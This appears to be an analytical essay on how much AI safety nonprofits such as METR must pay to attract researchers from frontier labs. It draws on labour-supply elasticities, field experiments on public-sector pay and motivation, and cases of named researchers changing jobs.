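However, a dollar in shares is worth less than a dollar in cash to most people, especially if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, points out that investors in the next funding round set the price of such shares, but employees become richer only when an outsider buys the shares for cash. When a larger company hires a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up, the remaining employees' options can become worthless. For a researcher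 who counts the lab's shares at half their official value, the lab's offer would be financially equal to a nonprofit salary of $750,000.

Matching the shares in cash would be expensive, but a large donor could afford it. METR had 35 staff in August 2026. Paying each of them an extra $600,000 a year would cost $21 million a year, and the $71 million in commitments that METR announced that month would cover this for a little over three years. Higher pay might still not attract enough people.

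### Why the best-paid researchers earn so much

Epoch AI estimates that the best-paid researchers earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at frontier labs, and perhaps hundreds of times as much as a postdoc. They may not be better at research by the same margin, because differences in pay can be far larger than the differences in ability behind them. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect, and it depends on two conditions.

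The first is that one person's work can reach a very large market. Any number of people can watch an actor's film, whereas a plumber can mend only one sink at a time. Wages reflect this difference in American data that Epoch AI cites, where an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median driver.

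An AI researcher's work can reach many people because a few models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users. A lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue might have to choose between two people to direct a project, one who would raise revenue by 1 per cent and one who would raise it by 1.1 per cent. The second is only a tenth better but would bring in $50 million more a year. At a company with $5 million in yearly revenue, the same difference would be worth $5,000.

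The second condition is that employers can't easily make up for lower quality by hiring more people. If two of the weaker candidates together could raise revenue by 2 per cent, the lab would hire both and have no reason to pay a fortune for the stronger one.

According to Epoch AI, limited computing power keeps labs from replacing an outstanding researcher with several very good ones. A frontier lab can run only so many large experiments, so it matters a great deal who chooses and interprets them. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab can run ten large experiments. An outstanding researcher gets useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they share the same ten experiments and end up with the same two insights.

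The illustration assumes that very good researchers all notice the same things. If each noticed something different, two or three of them might match the outstanding one. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers differ and can coordinate to some degree, and that a lab with many outstanding researchers would gain little from another. Pay can therefore be extreme only if such researchers are rare as well as useful.

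Competition between companies pushes pay up further. If a lab expects the winner of a race to automate large parts of the economy, even a slightly better chance of winning can be worth an enormous sum. 宁 describes the offers as a form of insurance, in which a company bids according to what it would lose if a rival hired the person. These offers are small compared with the companies' other costs. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips this year, and a researcher who prevents one failed training run may save millions. 宁 expects the premium to last only as long as the companies have the cash, and to move to other specialists when something else limits progress.

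Some of this pay may benefit society very little. Epoch AI compares it to the large sums that high-frequency traders spend to trade slightly faster than their rivals.

The superstar effect is a plausible account of the pay gap, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains. There is no good measure of a researcher's quality, since existing tests consist of small, isolated tasks. Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know the results of experiments that a competitor would have to pay heavily to repeat. And the labs may be wrong about how much better these researchers are.

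### Meta's offers in 2025

The best-known example of extreme pay is Meta's recruitment for a new "superintelligence" laboratory in the summer of 2025. Press reports claimed that Meta had offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

Meta made large offers to researchers at rival companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so publicly, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. Both speak for companies that Meta was recruiting from, so they had an interest in how the offers looked.

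The size and form of the payments remain in dispute. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said that the figure combined several kinds of compensation. A $100 million package spread over four years is worth $25 million a year and, unlike a bonus paid at once, may depend on the share price and on the employee staying. Later reports of packages worth several hundred million dollars over several years are also unconfirmed.

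The money doesn't seem to have enlarged Meta's research staff. 宁 cites figures from the data provider People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

In November 2026 the investor Jason Calacanis said on a podcast that a new computer-science graduate had received an offer, allegedly from Anthropic, of $40 million in shares over four years, according to 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026). The claim is unconfirmed. Even if it is true, one offer is weak evidence of what a nonprofit must pay an ordinary researcher. The worked example, which totals about a million dollars a year, is a better guide.

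### Whether the superstar effect applies to safety research

A safety researcher's work can reach as many people as a capability researcher's. A reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users could protect everyone who uses any model, and sharing it with one more company would cost almost nothing. This kind of reach makes a capability researcher worth $50 million more to a lab, but it brings no revenue to a nonprofit that publishes its method for free, so a donor or a government has to pay the salaries.

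The labs pay for some safety research from sales revenue. Customers won't trust an AI agent that deletes their files, so a researcher who makes agents more dependable adds to revenue just as a capability researcher does. This may be one reason safety and capability jobs have similar salaries. The labs have much less commercial reason to pay for research that might mainly show they should delay a product.

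Pay for safety researchers can also be very high even when nobody values the safety research itself that highly. If a lab would pay someone $10 million a year to improve its models, that person has to turn down $10 million a year to join a nonprofit. The superstar effect in capability research then sets the pay of the few people who are also outstanding at safety research.

How far more people can make up for less skill depends on the job. METR's investigators spend up to several weeks inside a lab, probably in teams of two to five, and a lab is unlikely to admit fifty people if the first five miss something. Choosing a research direction also depends more on judgement than on the number of people involved. More people do help with much other safety work. Several competent people trying to break a model's safeguards will probably find different weaknesses, and several groups can test a new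 method on different models.

A nonprofit that can't afford the most expensive researchers may lose less than the difference in pay suggests. In Epoch AI's illustration, a very good researcher produces two insights and an outstanding one produces three. Epoch AI's rough figures for their cost are $1 million and $30 million a year. A donor with $30 million could hire two very good researchers and spend the other $28 million on computing for further experiments, which might well produce more than three insights. This works only if money can buy the computing and more experiments can solve the problem. It doesn't help a new organisation that needs one person who can decide which experiments are worth running.

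## How many more researchers a higher salary brings

An employer that has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more researcher adds about *w*(1 + 1/*e*) to its wage bill, where *w* is the salary and *e* is the elasticity of labour supply. The formula is accurate only for small rises, so a nonprofit planning a large one needs a more exact version.

### The cost of one more hire

Suppose an employer raises the pay of all its *N* staff from *w* to *w*′. The number of new people it attracts is

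*eN*(*w*′ − *w*)/*w*.

The rises for existing staff cost *N*(*w*′ − *w*) a year. Dividing this by the number of new people gives *w*/*e* for each of them. Each also earns the new salary, so one more researcher costs

*w*′ + *w*/*e*,

or the new salary plus the old salary divided by the elasticity.

Suppose a nonprofit with 35 researchers raises pay by 25 per cent, from $400,000 to $500,000. At an elasticity of 1, its staff also grows by 25 per cent, or about nine people. The table shows the yearly cost of each new researcher at three elasticities, depending on who gets the higher salary.

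| Elasticity | New researchers | Everyone gets it | Newcomers and half the existing staff get it | Only newcomers get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 4 | $1.3 million | $0.9 million | $0.5 million |
| 1 | About 9 | $0.9 million | $0.7 million | $0.5 million |
| 2 | About 18 | $0.7 million | $0.6 million | $0.5 million |

If everyone gets the rise, the nonprofit spends an extra $3.5 million a year on people it already employs. That comes to $800,000 per newcomer at an elasticity of 0.5, which is more than the newcomer's own salary, and $200,000 at an elasticity of 2. The rise may also keep some existing staff who would otherwise have left for a frontier lab.

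An employer can rarely keep paying the higher salary only to newcomers. Someone who earns $400,000 beside a new colleague on $500,000 can ask for a rise or look for another job. Staff turnover also moves posts to the higher salary, though more slowly. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and their replacements start at $500,000, about two thirds of the original 35 posts will pay the higher salary after five years. An employer may be able to limit the higher salary to some staff for longer if it pays more for one scarce skill, as METR does for people who investigate cyberattacks, because other staff have less reason to expect the same.

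### People who move from other safety groups

A nonprofit that gains 18 researchers may add far fewer to the field. If 12 of them come from other safety groups, only six are new to the field. The 18 new salaries and the raises for existing staff cost $12.5 million a year, or about $2.1 million for each of those six. The other groups save the salaries of the 12 who left. If each earned $400,000, that saves $4.8 million a year and lowers the net cost to about $1.3 million per additional researcher. Only a donor who also funds the other groups benefits from that saving.

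The elasticity of supply to one employer is therefore normally higher than the elasticity for the whole field. A nonprofit can attract many more researchers by raising pay while the field hardly grows. The other groups may also raise salaries to keep their staff. Fewer people then move, and everyone's costs go up. If safety employers outside the labs had 600 researchers earning $400,000 each and all raised the salary to $500,000, an elasticity of 0.5 would bring in 75 more people and increase the total payroll by about $98 million a year.

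Within a year or two, higher pay can attract only people who already have the skills or can learn them quickly. Over ten years, it can also affect what students choose to study and which engineers retrain, so the field's elasticity should be higher in the long run. A single employer's elasticity may instead fall over time, as competitors raise their pay to match.

### Estimates from other occupations

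The first experimental estimate of the elasticity facing a single employer comes from Mexico. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the Mexican government's 2011 drive to hire 350 community development agents for poor and often violent municipalities. The government recruited at 106 sites, each randomly assigned to advertise a salary of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month.

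The higher wage attracted 26 per cent more applicants, although a difference of that size could have been due to chance. It also raised the share of selected candidates who took the government job from 43 per cent to 58 per cent. Together the two effects amount to about 71 per cent more recruits for 33 per cent more pay, an elasticity of about 2.15. Without the uncertain rise in applications, the elasticity would be 1.07.

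Outright refusals were almost as common at the higher wage. Most of the improvement came from recruiters being able to reach more candidates when they called back three or four weeks after the selection exam. Some of those they couldn't reach had probably taken another job or lost interest. An AI safety employer that tests candidates in several rounds might also gain from deciding faster, which costs much less than a pay rise.

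Dal Bó and colleagues collected earlier estimates, which came from events such as a change in the law and range from about 0.1 to 3.9. The last column of this table applies some of these estimates to the nonprofit with 35 researchers.

| Workers | Elasticity | Cost of one more researcher in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at US veterans' hospitals | 0 to 0.2 | $2.5 million or more |
| Teachers in Norway | 1.4 | $0.8 million |
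| Community agents in Mexico | 2.15 | $0.7 million |
| Nurses at individual hospitals, long run | 3.86 | $0.6 million |

Once the elasticity is above about 1, its exact value makes little difference to the cost. The cost climbs steeply as the elasticity falls below 0.5, so an employer would most like to rule out a very low elasticity.

The Mexican figure is hard to apply to AI safety because the Mexican applicants had such different alternatives. Only 14 per cent of them had a job at the time. Their last wage averaged 4,276 pesos, which lies between the two advertised wages, so only the higher offer beat what many of them had been earning. A nonprofit that raises its salary from $400,000 to $500,000 still offers about half of an ordinary frontier-lab researcher's total pay. Few lab researchers may respond to that rise and many more might respond to the next one, so an elasticity measured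 at one level of pay can be badly wrong at another.

### Public money and scientists' pay

Economists who study government research funding look at the pay of a whole profession. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer (2001) starts from the fact that spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average wage. If the number is fixed, a subsidy can only raise the wage. A single firm can still use a grant to hire more scientists, but it has to take them from other firms.

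In less extreme cases, the elasticity determines how extra money is split between higher pay and more researchers. If the whole field's budget grows by 10 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5, pay rises by nearly 7 per cent and the number of researchers by just over 3 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, these figures are reversed. The argument against more funding assumes that extra money raises pay by a larger percentage than it raises the amount of research, which is true only if the field's elasticity is below 1.

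Federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that the extra spending raised the pay of physicists by 6.2 per cent and of aeronautical engineers by 5 per cent. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers regardless of the spending.

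Romer thought that the supply of scientists responded weakly to pay because of how universities worked. The number of Americans taking a first degree in engineering was the same in 1995 as in 1981, and the number in computer science was about the same, even though personal computers and the internet had arrived in between. Science departments graded harshly and had little reason to expand. Students also knew little about pay. Romer had an assistant request application material from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none disclosed what its graduates earned.

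Foreigners responded much more. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates in natural science and engineering that American universities awarded each year grew from about 12,500 to 19,000. The number earned by citizens rose from 8,000 to 10,000, while the number earned by non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Romer concluded that the government should pay for more students through training grants and fellowships, instead of only subsidising firms that wanted to hire scientists.

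Romer's argument applies least well to AI safety where it is most pessimistic. Even if the world's supply of machine-learning researchers were fixed, safety employers could still grow by hiring people from capability research. Romer saw little benefit in moving scientists from one firm to another, because he doubted that a government could choose projects better than the market. A safety donor wants researchers to move, because the donor values safety research more than capability research.

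Safety funding is also too small to have much effect on pay across machine learning, where the labs and their investors spend far more. It is more likely to raise pay for the few people who can lead a safety group, since several funders may be bidding for the same ones. These people take years to train, so it is reasonable to assume that their supply is nearly fixed in the short run. That assumption would be a poor one for newcomers, who already outnumber the posts open to them.

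### What researchers give up for freedom

Some researchers accept lower pay for work they prefer. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) estimated how much pay biologists gave up for jobs that let them take part in open science, for example by publishing their results. It used data on 166 job offers made to 66 early-career biologists.

Across all the offers, jobs that allowed publication paid about the same as jobs that didn't. But firms that let their scientists publish also tend to recruit better scientists, who can command higher salaries. To remove this effect, Stern compared offers made to the same person and found that the jobs that allowed publication paid about 25 per cent less. When biologists ranked their offers, only 16 of 53 ranked the best-paid one highest for freedom to choose projects.

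The estimate is fragile because more than nine in ten of the offers allowed publication, so it depends on about a dozen that did not. The discount was smaller and only marginally significant among jobs outside universities.

Even if the discount is real, it is hard to estimate its size for AI researchers. The average salary offer in Stern's data was a little over $60,000, so the biologists were giving up roughly $15,000 a year. If the value of freedom stays at 25 per cent of pay, a nonprofit could compete for a researcher who receives $1 million at a lab by offering $750,000, but if it stays near $15,000, the nonprofit would have to offer almost as much as the lab. Lab safety teams publish research too, so a nonprofit can expect a discount only for whatever extra freedom it offers.

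Stern also did not measure the wish to prevent serious harm, which is probably the main reason a researcher would take a large pay cut to work on safety. That wish varies a great deal between people. Employers can hire the most committed at modest salaries, and each further rise attracts people less willing to give up pay. The elasticity depends on how many people there are at each level of commitment.

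None of these studies covered AI safety researchers, and it is unclear whether any study has. METR's pay rises can't show how many more researchers a higher salary brings, because lab pay was rising fast at the same time and METR's offers may have become no more attractive by comparison. A large employer could learn more by advertising similar posts at randomly chosen salaries, as the Mexican government did. With a few dozen hires a year the result would be imprecise, and candidates would probably tell each other about the different salaries. Recording how many people decline an offer at each salary, and where they go instead, would be easier and still useful.

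### Whether high pay attracts the wrong people

Some people in the field object to very high salaries even when there is money to pay them. They argue that safety research is unusually hard to judge, because nobody can yet check whether most of it will prevent a catastrophe. Someone who mainly wants the salary could publish papers and write persuasive grant proposals without making progress on any important problem. On this view, if the job paid $100,000, that person would stay at a lab and the employer would learn that they weren't committed, but a $250,000 salary would attract them and hide their lack of commitment.

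Supporters of the objection accept paying researchers enough to live comfortably in an expensive city, and think curiosity about the problem is as good a motive as wanting to help humanity. They worry mainly about people who choose research directions, because a manager can more easily check the work of an engineer who carries out someone else's plan, although fast engineering in a wrong direction is wasteful too.

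A low salary is a crude test of commitment, however, because what people sacrifice depends on their other offers. Someone who could earn $120,000 elsewhere gives up $20,000 to take a job at $100,000. A lab researcher who leaves $1 million for $500,000 gives up $500,000 and so shows more commitment, but a rule against hiring anyone who wants more than $250,000 would exclude the researcher and admit the first person. Low pay also favours people with savings and no children over people who care just as much about the work. Some people may also rule out a badly paid field before they know enough about it to care.

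Three field experiments tested whether better rewards attract less public-spirited applicants. The jobs were very different from AI research, but each experiment could isolate the effect of how an employer advertised the job.

### Experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia

In Mexico, higher pay attracted more able applicants who were no less motivated. At the sites that advertised 5,000 pesos, applicants had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs and did better on an intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about their motivation for public service. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that employers in general may value the qualities behind such motivation. However, applicants at the higher-paying sites were about ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year, though no less likely to have volunteered.

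The Mexican experiment did not examine how recruits performed after they were hired, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies (*The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*). The results therefore don't show whether recruits offered 5,000 pesos worked as hard as those offered 3,750.

In Uganda, advertising higher earnings did put off some of the most motivated people. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) worked with the charity BRAC, which was recruiting women as part-time health promoters to visit households in their own villages, give health advice and sell products such as soap and painkillers. One group saw a leaflet that promised at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2). Other leaflets advertised monthly earnings of up to 30,000 shillings or up to 200,000 (about $59).

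According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, advertising the highest earnings figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply at that figure. Women who read about high earnings were also more likely to think the job was mainly about making money. Those BRAC recruited with the highest figure carried out fewer checks on mothers before and after birth. After two years, they were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit.

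Disappointment may explain part of the difference in quitting. The leaflet stated the maximum a promoter could earn, and many recruits must have earned much less. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) attributes Deserranno's 14-point gap to an unpleasant surprise about earnings. An AI safety employer that pays the salary it advertises would not cause that surprise. The volunteers who didn't apply are better evidence for the objection to high pay, because they decided before they had earned anything.

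Ashraf and colleagues ran an experiment in Zambia, where the government was creating a new post for rural health workers. Posters in half of 48 districts presented the job as the start of a career that could lead to becoming a nurse or clinical officer, while posters in the other half presented it as a way to serve the community. The experiment did not vary pay, but its results bear on salaries because good career prospects, like high pay, are a personal reward that might attract ambitious people who care less about others.

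The posters could have changed how hard people worked as well as who applied. To separate these effects, the government gave all recruits the same information about careers and trained them together for a year. The researchers also asked recruits to divide 50 beans among cards that named the benefits of the job. When training began, recruits from the career districts put 38 per cent more weight on career prospects than the others. After training this difference had disappeared, so any difference in their work should come from the kind of person each poster had attracted.

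The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. On average these applicants appeared to care somewhat less about their communities, but the estimate was imprecise, and there was no difference among the strongest candidates, from whom selection panels mostly chose. The recruits from the career districts made 29 per cent more household visits than the other recruits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, about 16 per cent of young children were underweight, compared with 21 per cent elsewhere, though this estimate is also imprecise. The recruits from the career districts were no more likely than the others to leave within 18 months.

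Ashraf and colleagues explain the pattern by what talented people could earn elsewhere. A talented person with good alternatives will take a modestly rewarded public job only if the work itself matters to them, so the most talented applicants are also likely to be among the most committed. Better rewards attract some less committed people, but most of them are weaker candidates whom a good selection panel would reject.

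### Why the results differ, and what follows for safety employers

Part of the difference comes from what applicants inferred about the job from the pay. The Ugandan post was new and combined selling with health care, so the women used the earnings figure to judge which part mattered more. The highest figure in Uganda was almost thirty times the lowest, whereas the Mexican wages differed by a third. Candidates usually know what a safety nonprofit is for, so a salary of $500,000 should change their view of it less. A new organisation that describes its research vaguely has more reason to worry about the impression a high salary gives.

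The employers also differed in how well they could choose among applicants. The Zambian posts each drew more than seven applications, and panels of five people interviewed the candidates and saw their exam results. In Uganda, one recruiter chose from two or three women. An employer with many applicants and a good way to assess them can raise pay and still turn down the people who came only for the money, while an employer with few applicants has to hire many of the people the higher salary attracts.

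Ashraf and colleagues would expect a result like Zambia's under three conditions. The job must be widely known to benefit society, the people who select candidates must be able to recognise ability, and the job must pay less for ability than other jobs do.

AI safety research meets the first condition reasonably well, at least among people who have heard of it. It meets the second for engineers, since employers can use a work test to see whether someone can build and run an experiment. Judging who will choose a good research direction is much harder. Employers can look at earlier work or offer a trial period, but the fear of hiring uncommitted people remains plausible for research leaders. Checks after hiring can also help. A later study of disease surveillance, *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, found that financial incentives and monitoring by the community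 made a difference, while changes to recruitment made little. Safety research has no equally simple measure of output to reward, so outside review of a group's work is probably the closest substitute.

The third condition depends on how high the salary is. A researcher who could receive $1 million at a lab still needs some reason besides money to accept $500,000 without shares at a nonprofit. If the nonprofit matched the lab's total compensation, people could join it without caring about safety, and accepting the job would no longer be evidence of commitment.

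## What it takes to move a researcher out of a capability job

A nonprofit that wants to hire a capability researcher from a frontier lab has to offer at least that person's reservation wage. For a year's work this is roughly

*R* = *P* + *U* + *A* − *M*.

*P* is the researcher's present salary and bonus. *U* is the yearly value of unvested shares, which the lab has promised but the researcher would lose by leaving. *A* is the yearly sum that would make up for everything else the researcher would leave behind, such as good colleagues, computing power and career prospects. *M* is the pay the researcher would give up each year to do work that seems more important.

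Two people might do the same job at a lab for a salary of $450,000 and shares worth $600,000 a year. Each would want another $100,000 a year to make up for the colleagues and computing they would lose by leaving. One is indifferent to safety, while the other would give up $800,000 a year to work on it. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI researchers would want for those losses or would give up to work on safety, so the figures for both are only illustrations.

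| Yearly amount | Indifferent to safety | Strongly committed |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus (*P*) | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Unvested shares (*U*) | + $600,000 | + $600,000 |
| Colleagues, computing, prospects (*A*) | + $100,000 | + $100,000 |
| Pay given up for more important work (*M*) | − $0 | − $800,000 |
| **Reservation wage (*R*)** | **$1,150,000** | **$350,000** |

METR's main research job pays up to about $503,000. The committed researcher would accept $150,000 less than that maximum, and the indifferent one would want more than twice the maximum. At that salary, METR can recruit from the capability job only people who would give up about $650,000 a year for the work. METR can't tell who they are, and candidates have good reason to hide that they would accept less when they negotiate.

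If the lab's share price doubled, both reservation wages would rise by $600,000. The committed researcher would then want $950,000, and METR's offer would be far too low even though the researcher cared about safety as much as before. But a rising share price may also make some researchers more willing to leave, because someone who has already received a few million dollars in shares has less use for the next $600,000.

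A researcher who is committed to safety can still have a low *M*, because *M* depends on how they see their present job. Some capability researchers believe the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead of a careless one. A researcher who strongly believes this might be unwilling to give up anything to join a nonprofit.

Capability researchers who want to work on safety may also be able to move to a safety team at their own lab. Labs offer similar salaries for both kinds of work, so someone who changes teams can keep their salary, shares and access to computing power, and even a small *M* is enough. But the lab decides how many safety posts exist, and a donor can't simply pay for more. Many of the most committed people have probably changed teams already, so those still in capability jobs will on average have a lower *M* and cost a nonprofit more to hire.

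### What a nonprofit can offer besides pay

Researchers who leave a lab lose access to its unreleased models. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, notes that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can get. For each day the median researcher there works, AI agents do the equivalent of another 3.1 days. Outside researchers can run agents too, but only with public models. If those agents did two days of work instead of 3.1, the combined output of researcher and agents would fall by about a quarter, from 4.1 days to three. For an ambitious person, that could matter as much as a large pay cut.

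A donor can pay for computing power and the use of public models, which lowers *A*. The labs decide who gets early access to the newest models. METR is unusually well placed here, since it tests models before release and now has staff inside Anthropic. It refuses money from frontier labs but accepts computing power from them, according to 金融界. A new nonprofit without such arrangements would have to pay more to attract the same person.

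*A* can also be negative, when the new job is more pleasant or gives more freedom than the old one. Frazier and a co-author, who work at universities, turned down the labs partly because society needs people outside them who understand AI well enough to govern it. An independent group can let its staff publish findings that embarrass a lab. Some researchers value this freedom highly and others don't value it at all, so a nonprofit will do better to look for the ones who value it than to raise its offer to everyone.

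Regulation could also lower the salary needed to move a researcher. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more lab employees might join if there were a clear system of oversight, and that the field could then grow very quickly. Congress was discussing a bill that would require developers of large models to undergo outside safety audits. Such a law would give evaluators' findings more influence, which raises *M*, and make evaluation look like a safer career, which lowers *A*. Painter's organisation would benefit from the law, but his reasoning is plausible. It also suggests that some of the people METR can't hire at $503,000 would come for the same salary if the rules changed.

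### METR's recruits in 2026

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, would ideally expand its staff of 35 many times over. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, told Business Insider that the lack of people limited how many questions METR could study, especially about how AI systems reason internally.

Some people at the labs have accepted METR's offer. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace would help, and that engineers could build the technical means of doing so. But Benton sees a lack of political will, and doubts that it will appear while nobody outside the companies can see what their newest systems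 do. A lab could lose control of its models without the public finding out. At METR, Benton wants to show that independent checks are possible.

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at about the same time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He warned that AI could cause "immense harm" in the next five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

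Benton's essay doesn't mention pay, but a recruit from Anthropic would normally lose a good deal of money by joining METR, so the move suggests a high *M*. Benton already worked on safety, so caring about safety isn't enough to explain the move. Benton also had to believe that checking the labs from outside was more useful than doing research inside one. A nonprofit has to persuade recruits from a lab's safety team of that, while it has to persuade recruits from a capability team only that safety work is better than what they do now.

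Engels already worked on safety too, as did Ryan Greenblatt, another METR recruit. When a researcher moves between safety employers, the field grows only if someone new to safety eventually fills the gap. Suppose the old employer hires a newcomer 30 per cent of the time, hires from another safety group 50 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the post empty. If it hires from another group, that group has a vacancy with the same odds, and so on. The chain of vacancies can end only with a newcomer (30 per cent) or an empty post (20 per cent), so a newcomer enters the field in 60 per cent of cases. On these assumptions, a METR salary of $503,000 works out at about $840,000 per additional researcher.

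A move can do some good even if nobody new enters the field. Benton couldn't have given the public an independent assessment of Anthropic while working there. Anthropic's conditions for embedded evaluators would also bar a former employee at METR who still owned Anthropic shares from evaluating the company. But hiring from Anthropic's safety team does little to relieve the shortage of people that Barnes and Parikh described.

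*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a move in the opposite direction. Joe Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and led a team that studied how soon very capable AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The job gave Carlsmith the freedom to spend years working out what to think about AI, and Carlsmith felt lucky to have had a better version of the philosophy career a graduate student might dream of. In November 2025 Carlsmith left to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that describes how Claude should behave.

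It is hard to tell from this move how much the money or the work mattered. Anthropic probably pays more than a foundation, and only there can someone write the rules for Claude, so a person who cared only about pay would have gone, and one who cared only about safety might have too. Only people who take a pay cut reveal something about their *M*. Ajeya Cotra, who had written reports for the same research effort at Open Philanthropy, went to METR and wrote its May 2026 report on the risks of AI. Two people with similar knowledge and concerns can therefore disagree about where they are most useful, and a nonprofit won't recruit all of them by paying more.

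### People who leave capability research

Clear examples of people who left capability research at a lab for a safety nonprofit are hard to find. The best-known researcher to have switched to safety is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who did so in 2023 and founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025. But Bengio was a university professor and had no unvested lab shares to lose.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls Coxon a researcher but doesn't say what kind. Coxon had worked there for four months, and Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six. Under the share grant in the example above, worth $600,000 a year, an employee would receive $300,000 in shares at six months. Someone who left after four months would give up all of that rather than stay two more months.

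Coxon's resignation is good evidence that some people at the labs will give up a lot of money to leave. It is weaker evidence of how many would, partly because Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, a previous employer, and people with savings can afford to act on their beliefs. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had spent years at their companies and had presumably received their shares.

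A nonprofit can ask when a candidate's next shares are due. If it lets a recruit start two months later, it may avoid having to replace $300,000 in shares, and it loses only two months of work. Many candidates will also find it easier to leave at the end of a four-year grant than in the middle of one, unless the lab has given them new shares in the meantime.

Leaving a lab doesn't by itself produce safety research. Coxon's announcement drew over 115 million views and may have done more good than a year of experiments, but a donor who wants research needs a suitable job ready when people like Coxon resign.

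There may be quite a few such people. 金融界 reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four of the largest labs. If that count is roughly right, at least 900 of the signatories worked on something else, though not all of them on capability research. If 30 of those 900 joined METR, it would nearly double in size.

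Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Someone with an *M* of $5,000 might sign, but to join METR they would have to give up over a hundred times as much. Still, the letter suggests that nonprofits could approach people who are worried about AI and don't yet work on safety. A donor could learn a lot by having recruiters ask a hundred of them what job they would accept and at what salary.

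### The proposal to hire famous mathematicians

Some people have proposed paying the world's most gifted mathematicians and programmers from outside the field to work on alignment. The usual example is Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Versions of the idea have circulated online since at least 2014.

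The most developed proposal is Greg Colbourn's *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (2023), which suggested a fellowship that would pay Terence Tao, for instance, $5 million to work on alignment for a year. A panel of leading alignment researchers would choose whom to invite by naming people they would want on a "dream team" who were unlikely to work on alignment otherwise. Fellows could start with a two-week retreat, and their pay wouldn't depend on results. Colbourn was open to contracts of only three months and to sums of up to $1 billion, and thought an employer such as UCLA might want a gift too.

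Under Colbourn's rule for choosing fellows, everyone who accepted would be an additional researcher, at least for a year. But the five million dollars for one fellow could instead pay about ten METR researchers at the top of the salary range for METR's main research job, so the fellow would have to contribute as much as ten of them. That isn't absurd if one person's idea could change the whole field, but hiring the ten METR researchers would be much less risky.

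Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment nonprofit, said that MIRI would certainly pay the mathematician Terence Tao if he turned up wanting to work on alignment. But everyone Yudkowsky had consulted about such offers had told him that no salary would get a mathematician of Tao's calibre to take up a subject he found dull. Yudkowsky added that attempts with university professors hadn't worked particularly well.

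Yudkowsky's advisers believed that *A* in the sum above was practically unlimited. A professor's salary is small beside $5 million, and professors have no unvested shares to lose. Tao would instead give up a year of the mathematics he had chosen to do. Colbourn doubted that this was beyond price, because a mathematician with little interest in luxury could still spend the money on scholarships, prizes or a new institute, and so produce more mathematics than the lost year would have. A shorter contract would also reduce the loss.

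Colbourn and other supporters of the idea pointed to people who had changed jobs. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies recruited many mathematicians, including Abhinav Kumar, who left an associate professorship at MIT. This is the best evidence that top mathematicians will leave pure research, though it is unclear how much the money influenced them. The Chinese technology company Huawei recruited four Fields Medal winners, but they kept working on subjects close to their earlier research, so Huawei's success fits Yudkowsky's advice at least as well as Colbourn's proposal.

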